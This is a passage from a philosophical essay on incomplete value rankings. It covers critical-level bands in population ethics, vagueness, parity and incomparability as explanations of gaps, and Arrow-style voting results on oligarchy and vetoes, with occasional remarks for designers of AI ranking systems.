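| 1 | 990 | 1,000 | 2,000 | R, Q, P |
| 2 | 980 | 0 | 1,000 | R, P, Q |
| 3 | 970 | −1,000 | 0 | P, R, Q |
| 5 | 950 | −3,000 | −2,000 | P, R, Q |

R scores 1,000 more than Q at every c. P overtakes Q at c = 1,000/990, or about 1.01, and R at c = 2,000/990, or about 2.02. A band from 0 to 5 contains both points, so P is unranked against both Q and R. These two gaps are the fewest possible without reversing a principle. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, which requires R to be better than Q, holds in full, while Dominance Addition and Quality are uncertainly satisfied.

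The same band applies to lotteries. A coin toss between P and R has an expected value of 2,000 − 505c, which equals Q's at c = 0 and is higher at every other c in the band. The coin toss is therefore better than Q, although P alone is not.

The ranking depends on the band's position as much as its width. If the band runs from 3 to 5, every critical level in it gives the order P, R, Q, so no pair is left unranked. Quality now holds, but Q is worse than P, so the ranking violates Dominance Addition outright. The added people have good lives at welfare 1, yet at these critical levels each of them makes the outcome worse.

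To avoid this for P and Q, the band has to start below 1.01. But Dominance Addition covers added people at any positive level, so the band must start at 0 or lower to avoid an outright violation in every case. The top of the band has to be at least as high as any level that counts as very low positive welfare. Otherwise, enough lives just above the top would be better than P at every c, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

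A single critical level can't meet both requirements. At c = 0 it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and above 0 it leads to what Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding terrible lives can be better than adding a larger number of good ones. At c = 3, for example, adding ten people at −100 (a value of −1,030) is better than adding 1,000 people at 1 (a value of −2,000). With a band from 0 to 5, neither population ranks above the other, because the order is reversed at c = 0.

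The band also does reasonably well on Arrhenius's theorem from five weaker conditions. Three of the conditions compare populations of the same size, and a ranking by total welfare satisfies them at every c. Weak Quality Addition holds at c = 5 but fails at c = 0, where enough barely good lives make up for the terrible ones. Weak Non-Sadism holds at c = 0 but fails at c = 5. The band's ranking therefore satisfies three conditions and leaves the other two uncertain, without violating any outright.

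But some of the gaps are hard to accept. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley points out that views of this family, which he calls critical-range views, avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions only through radical incompleteness. However good one population is and however bad another, some third population is neither worse than the good one nor better than the bad one. Here, R is such a population. It forms a gap with P. It also forms a gap with ten people at −100, because at c = 5 their value is −1,050, which is higher than R's −2,000. A system with this band therefore cannot rank 1,000 mildly good lives against ten lives of terrible suffering.

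Bossert and colleagues also correct a common mistake by showing that adding someone produces a gap only if that person's level is strictly between the ends of the band. With a band from 0 to 5, adding someone at exactly 5 is an improvement, because it adds 5 − c, which is zero at c = 5 and positive at every lower c. Adding someone at exactly 0 makes things worse. Some philosophers instead require V(c) to be strictly higher at every c when population sizes differ. If the band includes its ends, this version produces gaps at the ends too. On either version, two populations of different sizes are never equally good, because their values can coincide at only one c.

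### Why only the critical level can vary

Total and average welfare together gave the same two gaps as the band from 0 to 5, so a designer might think that either set would do. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, show that the choice matters once there is risk. They start from an expected multi-utility ranking and add three requirements:

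- Basic axioms for outcomes without risk: Pareto when the same people exist, anonymity when the numbers are the same, and continuity in people's welfare.
- Same-Population Completeness: the ranking has no gaps between outcomes in which the same people exist.
- Personal Good: suppose everyone has the same chance of existing in two lotteries. If everyone also has the same prospects given that they exist, the lotteries are equally good. If some people have clearly better prospects in one lottery and everyone else's are the same, that lottery is better.

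"Clearly better" here means stochastically dominant, so the chance of reaching each level of welfare is at least as high, and for some level it is higher.

Personal Good is what excludes average welfare. Consider two lotteries on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann at 10 and Carl at 2 | three others at 10 |
| Lottery 2 | Ann at 10 | three others at 10 and Carl at 2 |

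Each of the five people has a one-half chance of existing in either lottery, and the same welfare in both if they exist. Personal Good therefore implies that the lotteries are equally good. But average welfare is 6 or 10 in Lottery 1, with an expected value of 8, and 10 or 8 in Lottery 2, with an expected value of 9. If average welfare is one of the functions, the lotteries can't be equally good, whatever the other functions are. Under critical-level utilitarianism, both lotteries have an expected value of 21 − 2.5c.

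The example also contains the main idea of the proof. Moving Carl from one side of the coin toss to the other must leave the expected value unchanged under every function in the set, so Carl must add the same amount to whichever population he joins. This is true of anyone, so each function must be a sum of separate contributions, one per person. By anonymity, a contribution depends only on the person's welfare, and it can be written as f(welfare) − c, where f is continuous and increasing. Same-Population Completeness then requires all the functions to share the same f and differ only in c, since otherwise they would give conflicting rankings of some outcomes with the same people in them.

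Lederman and colleagues call the result expected critical-set generalized utilitarianism. "Generalized" refers to f, which can give extra weight to the worse-off. If c can take more than one value, its possible values form a bounded band, provided that some lives are good enough to improve a population and some are bad enough to worsen one.

Besides the average, the theorem excludes several well-known functions from the set, including variable-value views, on which extra lives count for less as the population grows, and rank-discounted views, on which the weight of a person's welfare depends on how many people are worse off. It also excludes gaps in the ranking caused by disagreement about equality, such as the one between (5, 2) and (3, 3), but only because Same-Population Completeness assumes there are none. The theorem therefore gives a designer who wants those gaps no reason to give them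 up.

An egalitarian may dispute Personal Good because they care about how people fare relative to one another in each outcome, and not only about each person's prospects. Under Personal Good, a coin toss that puts Ann and Ben both at 10 or both at 0 is as good as one that decides which of them is at 10 and which is at 0.

The theorem also allows an extreme ranking in which c can be any number, so that no two populations of different sizes are comparable. Lederman and colleagues argue against this with an example of two lotteries. In both, one person exists for certain and a second person has a one-half chance of existing. Everyone who exists has welfare 2 in one lottery and welfare 1 in the other, so the lottery with welfare 2 is better. If the second person's chance of existing in that lottery rises to 0.51, its lead becomes 1.52 − 0.01c, which is negative only when c is above 152. The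 extreme ranking includes such values of c, so this tiny change in probability would make the two lotteries incomparable. With a band from 0 to 5, the lottery with welfare 2 remains better.

The choice of continuity axiom needs care because no bounded band satisfies the Archimedean axiom. Lederman and colleagues list this axiom alongside strong independence and mixture continuity when they explain where expected multi-utility rankings come from. It requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is better than Y. With a band from 0 to 5, for example, adding a person at 5 to P is an improvement, and lowering someone in P by 1 is a loss. At c = 5, the improvement adds nothing and the loss still reduces value by 1, so no lottery between the two is better than P, however small the chance of the loss.

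The theorem still holds, because it assumes an expected multi-utility ranking directly. McCarthy and colleagues' weaker condition also allows the band. Raising one person's welfare by 1 adds 1 at every c, and any other difference between two lotteries is at most some finite multiple of that, so a list containing only that difference satisfies the condition. But a designer who assumes too much continuity may accidentally remove every gap in the ranking. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık, 2018) extends a result of Dubra's to show that mixture continuity and a stronger Archimedean property together make a ranking complete if it places at least one option above another and meets a weak consistency condition.

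Lederman and colleagues also prove that the band shrinks to a single c under Negative Dominance, a further axiom about lotteries. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses this axiom to argue against gaps in general.

### Greedy neutrality

Many people think that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and notes how much people rely on it. For example, when economists value road safety, they count the lives saved but almost never the descendants those people will have. The intuition seems to require gaps in the ranking because it covers a range of welfare levels. By the small improvement argument, these additions can't all tie with adding no one, because adding someone at welfare level 4 is clearly better than adding her at level 1.

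A critical band captures the intuition in this form, but Broome argues that the neutrality it provides is "greedy", because neutral additions can cancel out real harms and benefits. Suppose a policy lowers each of the ten people in P from 100 to 99, which is worse at every c. Now suppose the policy also adds ten people at 4, within the band from 0 to 5. The value of the new population is 1,030 − 20c, compared with 1,000 − 10c for P. The difference, 30 − 10c, is positive when c is below 3 and negative when c is above 3. Neither outcome therefore ranks above the other, although one would expect a bad change and a neutral change to add up to a bad one.

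If the band runs from a to b, adding n people at a level w inside it can absorb any total loss smaller than n(w − a) and any total gain smaller than n(b − w). With a band from 0 to 5, ten people at 4 can absorb any loss below 40 or any gain below 10. A million people at 4 can absorb a loss of almost 4 million, about as much as 40,000 people would lose by falling from 100 to 0.

Broome's main example is global warming. He expects it to kill tens of millions of people, but also to change how many people are ever born, and changes in population tend to persist through later generations. If those changes are neutral in the greedy sense, they will probably absorb the harm of the deaths, making global warming neither good nor bad overall. The same would apply to taxes, education and almost any other large policy. Broome finds this absurd and concludes that there can be at most one neutral level.

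Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that the objection confuses two meanings of "neutral". In the first sense, a neutral change leaves the value of the world as it was, so it can never affect how other changes add up. In the second, a neutral change on its own makes the world neither better nor worse. A gap is neutral only in the second sense, which does not imply that one may ignore the change when something else happens too.

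Rabinowicz adds that Broome's own view has much the same problem. Broome accepts a single neutral level but holds that its position is vague. In Rabinowicz's example, Adam and Eve drop from welfare levels of 30 and 40 to 3, while 100 people are born at 3. The change raises total value from 68 to 204 if the neutral level is 1, but lowers it from 64 to 0 if the neutral level is 3. If the level is vague between 1 and 3, it is also vague whether the change made the world worse, despite the enormous loss to Adam and Eve.

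Broome also objects that the gaps are unexplained, since adding a person does not seem to involve a clash between different kinds of value. Rabinowicz answers with a general account of "better", on which one outcome is better than another if every permissible preference ordering ranks it higher. Adding a person at 4 then leaves a gap because it is permissible to prefer either outcome. This account has the same structure as a multi-utility ranking, with permissible preference orderings in place of value functions. It also gives the designer a reason to include a given c in the band.

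These replies show that greedy neutrality is coherent, but they do not make it more useful. Broome wanted neutrality so that one could leave population out when judging a policy, and Rabinowicz agrees that gaps do not allow this. A system that ranked climate policies with a band from 0 to 5 would leave many of them unranked, including some disastrous for everyone alive.

A narrower band would leave fewer gaps. Qizilbash's *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality* argues that one version of the neutral-range view can answer the complaint that the range is too wide. But a designer can narrow the band only so far. Even for P, Q and R alone, it has to extend from below 1.01 to above 2.02. If it started any higher, Q would be worse than P, and if it ended any lower, R would be better than P. This width keeps the ranking from violating Dominance Addition or Quality, but it also makes the ranking's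 neutrality greedy.

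## Vagueness, parity and imprecision as explanations of the gaps

A critical band from 0 to 5 leaves P (ten people at 100) and R (1,000 people at 3) unranked because P is better at some critical levels in the band and R is better at others. The method does not settle whether the word "better" is too vague to determine which is better, whether they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, or whether they stand in no relation at all. All three views can leave exactly the same pairs unranked, but they differ on what a system should store about such a pair and what it may conclude from it.

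### Vague betterness

Broome defends the first view in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He argues that every gap in betterness is soft, meaning that it is unsettled whether one option is better, the other is better, or they are equally good. In a hard gap, it would be definite that none of these holds.

Broome assumes a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. On this theory, a vague word has many admissible precise meanings, called sharpenings, and a sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of them. "Tall" has a sharpening for each height at which one could reasonably draw the line. On his view, each sharpening of "better than" is a complete ranking, and none is privileged.

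If the critical level is vague between 0 and 5, each level in that range gives one sharpening. P is better than R at 3 but not at 0, so it is neither definitely better nor definitely not better. But at every level one of the two is at least as good as the other, so it is definitely true that one of them is, even though it is indeterminate which. A designer who takes this view stores a set of complete rankings, as in a multi-utility ranking, but has not really given up completeness, because it holds on every sharpening.

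Hard and soft gaps have different implications for a series of choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother and trying to join the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe journey in order to stay, then leaves the next day by a more dangerous route. If there is a hard gap between staying and each journey, he never chose a worse option over a better one, yet he ends up with a worse journey than he could have had. If the gaps are soft, then on every sharpening either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. So he definitely chose wrongly at least once, though there may be no fact about which choice was wrong.

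A system that gives up R for P, and then P for Q (ten people at 101 and 990 at 1), is in the same position. The first swap is an improvement only if the critical level is above 2.02, and the second only if it is below 1.01, so there is no critical level at which both are improvements.

### The collapsing argument

Broome's original argument against hard gaps used what he called the collapsing principle, which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The thought is that Y clearly has the stronger claim to being better, since this is ruled out for X but not for Y.

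Suppose, with invented salaries, that a legal career is definitely better than a clarinettist's if it pays over 120,000 a year, and that the two form a hard gap if it pays between 90,000 and 110,000. Between 110,000 and 120,000, it is unsettled whether the legal career is better. At 115,000, it is definite that the clarinettist's career is not better, but not definite that the legal career is not better. The collapsing principle then implies that the legal career is definitely better, which contradicts the assumption that this was unsettled. The same goes for every salary in that range, so a hard gap cannot have vague edges, though few people would say that its edges are exact to the penny.

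The main objection is a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers to spend his holidays in large countries but does not care how large they are beyond that. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might count as better than Ireland, so the collapsing principle implies that France is definitely better. This requires France to be definitely large. But comparing France with China in the same way shows that France is definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

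Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true. But he points out that Elson's preference is contrived and contains no hard gap, and he still counts the principle as some evidence against hard gaps. Erik Carlson pointed out that a weaker version survives Elson's example and still excludes hard gaps. Under this version, it follows only that Y is definitely either better than X or equally good. Andersson and Herlitz defend it, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it.

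He relies more on the observation that comparisons seem to come in degrees. As the legal salary rises from 95,000 to 105,000, the case for law over the clarinet should get stronger. Vagueness explains this, because more and more sharpenings favour law. In a hard gap, by contrast, law has exactly the same standing against the clarinet at both salaries.

Ruth Chang, writing in the same volume, objects that vagueness can be resolved by stipulation, but hard choices cannot. If it is unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald, someone can decide to call him bald, and that settles the question. A student torn between investment banking and interior design settles nothing by declaring that banking is better. For an AI designer, this is the most practical point of disagreement, because if a gap were only loose language, she could pick a sharpening at random and lose nothing. Broome is not committed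 to that, since he thinks the student can go wrong, but he needs to explain why a random pick would be a mistake.

### The argument from comparative words

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's linguistic argument against gaps relies partly on the premise that a good thing is always better than one that is not good. This premise is stronger than it looks because the standard for "good" shifts with context, as it does for "tall".

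Suppose that the clarinettist's career forms a gap with a legal career at 100,000, and also with one at 99,000. Suppose also that a career counts as good if it is better than law at 99,000. Law at 100,000 is good and the clarinettist's career is not, so law at 100,000 is better and there is no gap between them. The same reasoning would remove any gap that remains after a small change to one of the options.

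Risberg and Carlsson defend incomparability against arguments from this premise. A defender of gaps could answer by keeping only a weaker premise, that something good is never worse than something that is not good. Transitivity guarantees this in the example, because if the clarinettist's career were better than law at 100,000, it would also be better than law at 99,000, and would therefore be good. Transitivity does not support the stronger premise, so the defender can ask why they should accept it.

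Broome does not need this answer, because the stronger premise can hold on every sharpening. A designer can also avoid the dispute by building a system around the relation "definitely better", which leaves gaps even if the English word "better" does not.

### Parity and incomparability

Chang believes that some options are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, she explains it in terms of the difference in value between two options, which can have both a size and a direction.

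| Relation | Size of the difference | Direction of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | above zero | favours one option |
| Equally good | zero | none |
| On a par | above zero | none |
| Incomparable | there is no difference, not even zero | none |

Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. They were creative in very different ways, so the difference between them is not zero, but it favours neither. That difference may be smaller than the one between Mozart and an artist with no talent. Nothing is on a par with itself. Parity is also not transitive, since Mozart could be on a par with each of two sculptors even though one is better than the other.

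Chang argues that there could be a fourth relation by imagining people who recognise only "better" and "worse". When two fish are equally good, these people call them incomparable. They have overlooked a relation, and she thinks that people who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equally good" may have overlooked one too. If so, the meaning of "comparable" does not settle how many relations there are, though the story shows only that a fourth is possible.

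Chang has a further argument that parity exists, which Andersson and Herlitz summarise. A very bad novelist is clearly worse than a good poet, so the two are comparable. If improving the novelist by a small step in a single respect can never make a comparable pair incomparable, then a good novelist reached by such steps is also comparable with the poet, even where neither is better and they are not equal. Critics have questioned this argument. It has the same form as the sorites paradox, in which adding one grain never turns a few grains into a heap, so anyone who attributes the gaps to vagueness will distrust it.

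Joseph Raz thinks that options in a gap are simply incomparable, and that people are sometimes right to refuse to compare them. On his view, being unwilling to consider trading time with one's spouse for money is part of having a close relationship.

A partial order records only whether one option is at least as good as another, so it represents parity and incomparability identically. A designer who believes in parity has to add a label to the pair, and perhaps a rough measure of how far apart the options are. Chang has proposed building parity into AI systems. A designer who agrees with Raz has nothing to add, but she should not let the system treat the missing ranking as a gap that more data could fill.

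### Breaking the chain to the Repugnant Conclusion

One route to the Repugnant Conclusion uses the principle that for any population at a positive level of welfare, some larger population at a slightly lower positive level is better. Arrhenius calls this principle Quantity. Some larger population at welfare level 99 is better than a population at level 100, some still larger one at 98 is better than that, and so on down to an enormous population at 1. By transitivity, the enormous population at 1 is better than the population at 100.

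Gaps between neighbours break this chain. The ranking can also put the first population above the last, because "not better than" is not transitive even when "better than" is. But this looks odd if the gaps are plain incomparability. Populations at 60 and 59 would be incomparable, while populations at 100 and 1, which differ far more, would be easy to compare.

Parfit avoided the oddity by saying that the neighbours are comparable, but only imprecisely. He thought the most plausible answer to whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius is that they were imprecisely equally great. Chang objects that imprecise equality cannot be a kind of equality, because equality is transitive and imprecise equality is not. She concludes that Parfit was describing parity.

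Parfit and Chang also disagree about how much the solution requires. Parfit held that lives in some range are so good that no number of people below that range could make a better outcome. Chang finds this too strong, because if the range were upper-middle-class lives, even infinitely many people only slightly less well off could not outweigh any population in it. With parity, the chain still breaks as long as some neighbouring outcomes are on a par, even if an outcome further along is better than some of those in the range.

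### Parfit's change of mind and Arrhenius's replies

Parfit at first attributed imprecision to differences in population size. Arrhenius criticised this and urged him to appeal to conflicts between values instead. Both were due to publish in the same journal issue. Parfit took the advice at the last minute, but Arrhenius's criticism appeared unaltered, so it addressed a view Parfit no longer held.

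The new view covers more cases because values can conflict whatever the sizes of the populations. A gap that arises only from different numbers cannot affect the many principles in the impossibility theorems that compare populations of the same size. Parfit had in mind a conflict between the quality of the best things in life, such as art, science and deep friendship, and the quantity and equality of welfare. In his main example, the equalising step from 101 and 95 to 99 improves equality and total welfare but makes the best things in the best lives slightly worse. Parfit admitted that a gap here is hard to believe, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion even harder to believe.

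Arrhenius replies that this step may involve no conflict. The best things may improve for everyone who rises from 95, a gain in quality as well as in equality. Or the best things may stay exactly the same while only the suffering becomes more evenly spread.

Parfit could answer that the best things must disappear at some point as welfare falls to the level of lives barely worth living. Arrhenius denies this too, because welfare here is measured over a whole life. A life of sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering could be barely worth living and still contain all the best things. Parfit called a world of such lives Roller-Coaster Z and said that it raised questions he would not discuss.

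He might have accepted the Repugnant Conclusion for Roller-Coaster Z and rejected it only for Drab Z, where life offers little besides muzak and potatoes. But Arrhenius shows that accepting it for Roller-Coaster Z leads to accepting it for Drab Z. Suppose everyone in Roller-Coaster Z has welfare 1 and everyone in an equally large Drab Z has welfare 2. Drab Z is then better by Egalitarian Dominance. If Roller-Coaster Z is better than the original excellent population, then by transitivity so is Drab Z.

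The only way to avoid this is to claim that no drab life is better than a roller-coaster life barely worth living. Arrhenius imagines a roller-coaster life slightly too painful to be worth living. A drab life that is worth living is surely better. Adding a few happy days to the painful life could make it barely worth living but still worse than the drab one.

His last reply is that the argument doesn't need trades in which a few people lose a great deal so that many can gain a little, where a gap might seem plausible. It can use Non-Elitism instead, which needs only a slight loss to one of the best-off at each step. For instance, one person drops from 101 to 100 while a thousand people rise from 95 to 100, so each gain is larger than the only loss. Repeating such steps gives the same result as Parfit's example, and it is hard to find two values in conflict at any of them.

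These replies are strong objections to Parfit. They also count against parity as an explanation, because parity typically holds between options that are good in very different ways, but neighbouring lives in a chain of roller-coaster lives differ only in how much suffering they contain.

### Vague thresholds

Vagueness can break the chain without a conflict of values at each step. *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) illustrates this with a ranking that has a threshold S. Lives above S are very good and lives below −S are very bad. The better population has the higher number of very good lives minus very bad ones, and total welfare breaks ties.

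Suppose S is vague between 40 and 59, and consider only whole numbers, so that S has twenty sharpenings. If S is exactly 50, Quantity fails for the drop from 51 to 50, because no number of lives at 50 outweighs one at 51. On the other nineteen sharpenings, a large enough population at 50 is better. Quantity likewise fails for each one-point drop between 60 and 40 on only one sharpening, and it never fails for one-point drops outside this range. So Quantity has no definite counterexample, even though a population at 100 is better than any population at 3 on all twenty sharpenings.

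Non-Elitism has no definite counterexample either. Of the conditions in Arrhenius's theorems, this ranking definitely violates only Inequality Aversion, under which small gains to enough people can make up for large losses to others. Thomas rejects that condition anyway, because it implies that barely perceptible gains could make up for the loss of all real joy in the world.

He compares choosing between theories to looking for Fred, who is known only to be tall, in a room with two men. If one man is definitely not tall and the other is a borderline case, the second is more likely to be Fred. Similarly, a theory on which Quantity is almost definitely true fits people's intuitions better than one on which it is definitely false. Vagueness therefore leaves open theories that the theorems seemed to exclude.

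Thomas is not optimistic about the theories themselves, because Parfit's version faces an argument about risk. In this argument, A is a world of many excellent lives, Z is a larger world of lives barely worth living, and Z+ is like Z but with ten times as many people. On Parfit's view, A is better than Z+, which is better than Z. Surely Z+ for certain is better than a gamble that gives A with a low enough probability, say one in a hundred, and otherwise Z. But then the difference in value between A and Z can be at most about a hundred times the difference between Z+ and Z. Parfit also held that extra lives do not lose value as their number grows. A world like Z+ with a trillion times as many people would therefore exceed Z in value by far more than A does, so it would be better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. Thomas adds that imprecision is no defence, since one difference can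 be more than a million times another without being any exact multiple of it.

### Lexical priority and radical gaps

Thomas's ranking gives very good lives lexical priority, meaning that one more very good life outweighs any number of merely good lives. Thornley derives a dilemma for all such views from transitivity and two other assumptions. One is that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the comparison. The other is that a finite series of slight changes, such as an extra second of pain, connects any two lives.

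A series of lives that runs from wonderful to barely good must include a life that no number of the next, slightly worse lives can be better than. If the ranking is complete, that single life is better than any number of lives with one more second of pain. If the ranking has gaps, they are radical, meaning that adding more of the slightly worse lives can take a population from worse than the single life to unranked against it, but never to better.

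Ordinary gaps, by contrast, disappear when one option improves enough. At the same pay, a job with a 40-hour week is worse than one with a week that is a minute shorter. Raising the pay for the longer week might make the two jobs hard to compare, but a big enough raise would make it the better job.

Giving up lexical priority does not remove the problem. Thornley considers views on which enough good lives of any kind can outweigh anything, and starts a new series from a long, turbulent life that is just worth living. Each later life has one more second of pain, until the lives are bad. Any number of good lives is better than an empty world, and any number of bad lives is worse, so good lives have a kind of absolute priority over bad ones even on these views. In a complete ranking, a single second of pain must make the difference between good and bad lives. In a ranking with gaps, adding some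 of the lives in the middle makes a population neither better nor worse, and the gaps are again radical. As with critical bands, the gaps extend in both directions, so some number of these middling lives is neither worse than Heaven nor better than Hell.

Appealing to vagueness avoids radical gaps, because every sharpening is complete, but it means accepting the other side of the dilemma. Thornley reports that Toby Handfield and Rabinowicz object that it is still hard to believe that one life could be better than any number of slightly worse ones, even if it is indeterminate where this happens. A designer who gives a system a set of lexical sharpenings accepts that claim on every sharpening, and avoids only having to say which second of pain makes the difference.

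## Incomplete rankings in voting and preference aggregation

The theorems about populations take each person's welfare as a known number. Voting theory uses only each person's ranking of the options, which doesn't show how strongly they prefer one option to another or how one person's gain compares with another's loss. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule can combine such rankings into one social ranking and also meet a few mild conditions. The proof requires the social ranking to be complete, so allowing gaps in it removes the contradiction, unlike in population ethics, but the rules that then become available have serious faults.

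### Arrow's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result whatever rankings people have.
- Social ordering: the result is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one whose strict preferences society always shares.
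- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

No rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Independence is the least familiar condition, and two sets of votes, starting with Condorcet's, illustrate what it requires.

| Voter | Condorcet's profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
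| 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A |

In both profiles, voter 1 prefers A to C and the other two voters prefer C to A, so independence requires society to rank A against C the same way in each. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, violates independence. In Condorcet's profile all three options score 3, so A and C tie. In the second profile B scores 4, C scores 3 and A scores 2, so C ranks above A.

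Majority voting satisfies independence because each comparison uses only the votes on that pair. But it violates social ordering, since in Condorcet's profile it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

### Oligarchy

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, proved that if the social ranking must still be transitive but may leave some pairs unranked, Arrow's other conditions lead to an oligarchy. This is a group of people, possibly a single dictator, such that society ranks A above B whenever all of them do, and leaves the pair unranked whenever two of them disagree about it.

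*Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) gives a proof that is easy to follow if nobody is indifferent between any two options. Under independence, how society ranks A and B depends only on who prefers A to B. A group is "winning" if society adopts its preference when exactly its members prefer one option to the other.

1. A group that wins on one pair wins on every pair. Suppose a group wins on A over B. Let its members rank the options A, B, C and everyone else B, C, A. Society puts A above B because the group wins, and B above C because everyone does. By transitivity it puts A above C, which only the group prefers. Similar steps reach every other pair.
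2. If two groups win, the people who belong to both also win. Condorcet's profile shows why. If voters 1 and 3 are a winning group, and so are voters 1 and 2, then society puts A above B and B above C, and by transitivity A above C. Only voter 1 prefers A to C, so voter 1 wins alone.
3. A winning group still wins when more people join it. Let the original members rank A, B, C, the new members A, C, B, and everyone else C, A, B. Society puts A above B because everyone does, and B above C because the original group wins. It therefore puts A above C, which exactly the enlarged group prefers.
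4. By step 2, the people who belong to every winning group are themselves a winning group. It has at least one member, since Pareto forbids society to side with nobody against everybody. By step 3, a group wins if and only if it contains all of these people, and they are the oligarchs.

A complete social ranking allows only one oligarch. If two oligarchs disagreed about A and B, neither side would include every oligarch, so society could not rank the pair.

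A much weaker requirement than completeness also leads to a dictator. Endriss and Grandi report a 2009 theorem by Maria Silvia Pini and colleagues, which shows that this happens if the social ranking must always contain an option at least as good as all the others, or one at least as bad. Endriss and Grandi add that requiring the ranking to compare at least one pair would be enough. That requirement rules out an oligarchy of two people, because every pair would be unranked if their rankings were exactly opposite. The theorem about oligarchies also holds if people's own rankings have gaps. Endriss and Grandi show that the converse also holds in that setting, because every oligarchy satisfies the remaining conditions.

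### One dissenter in a thousand

In voting theory, anonymity means that the result stays the same when people swap rankings. Under anonymity, if one person is an oligarch, everyone must be. With a slightly stronger Pareto condition, this leaves a single rule, on which A is at least as good as B only if everyone thinks so. The rule produces a multi-utility ranking with people's preferences in place of the value functions. A designer can leave out an eccentric value function, but she cannot leave out an eccentric person without violating anonymity.

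In Condorcet's profile, every pair splits two to one, so the unanimity rule leaves all three pairs unranked. That seems reasonable because the votes are symmetrical, but the rule also leaves A and B unranked when 999 people prefer A and one prefers B. If a system may choose any option that no other option beats, it may then choose B against the wishes of 999 people. Unanimity is also unlikely in a large group. Even if each of 1,000 people independently had a 99% chance of preferring A to B, the chance that all of them would do so is about 1 in 23,000.

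The unanimity rule fully satisfies Arrow's conditions of Pareto, independence, non-dictatorship and unrestricted domain, as well as anonymity. None of these is merely "uncertainly satisfied", as some principles were when rankings had gaps in population ethics. But the rule ranks very little. *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016) quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard's view of oligarchies in general, which is that a small one is undemocratic and that in one that includes everybody, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

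### Weaker kinds of consistency

Gibbard wrote about a different way to relax Arrow's conditions, which keeps completeness and weakens transitivity. A ranking is quasi-transitive if "better than" is transitive but "equally good" need not be. Amartya Sen had found a rule that produces quasi-transitive rankings and satisfies Arrow's other conditions. It follows the unanimity rule but counts every disagreement as a tie. Duddy and Piggins compare Sen's rule with the unanimity rule on a profile in which the voters rank the options A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. They add a third rule, which records the share of people who prefer one option to another.

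| Pair | Votes | Disagreement as a gap | Disagreement as a tie | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2–1 | unranked | tied | 2/3 |
| B over C | 2–1 | unranked | tied | 2/3 |
| A over C | 3–0 | A above C | A above C | 1 |

The ranking is transitive if disagreements are treated as gaps but not if they are treated as ties, because then A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A is better than C. Both rules rank the same options above the same others, so they give the dissenter the same power. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969–70, Gibbard (2014) proved that every rule available on Sen's route is what he called a liberum veto oligarchy, after the rule that let a single deputy block a decision in the old Polish parliament.

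Acyclicity is weaker still, since it only forbids circles of "better than". Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that if social preference is acyclic and the rule satisfies Pareto, independence and positive responsiveness, then someone has a veto (summarised in Ferejohn and Grether, 1977, *Some new impossibility theorems*). Having a veto means that society never ranks B above A when that person prefers A to B. Positive responsiveness means that if A and B are tied, one person changing their mind in favour of A is enough to break the tie.

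Without positive responsiveness, a supermajority rule can avoid both cycles and vetoes, but only when there are few options. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2021) describes a rule for m options that ranks A above B only if more than (m − 1)/m of the voters with a preference favour A. The proof that this rule avoids cycles resembles Eckersley's proof that some link in a cycle of n links fails with probability at least 1/n, with voters in place of possible orderings. A cycle would have at most m links, and fewer than 1/m of the voters would oppose each one, so at least one voter would agree with them all. That voter's own ranking would then be circular, which is impossible.

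The threshold is two-thirds with three options and 90% with ten, so a vote of 999 to 1 is easily enough. With 1,000 options, more than 999 of the 1,000 people must agree, so a single dissenter can block again. Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, showed that this problem extends beyond the supermajority rule. If an acyclic rule satisfies independence, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support, then someone has a veto whenever there are at least as many options as people. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, dropped the last two assumptions and found that when options outnumber people, someone can still veto at least a certain number of pairs.

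### Degrees of social preference

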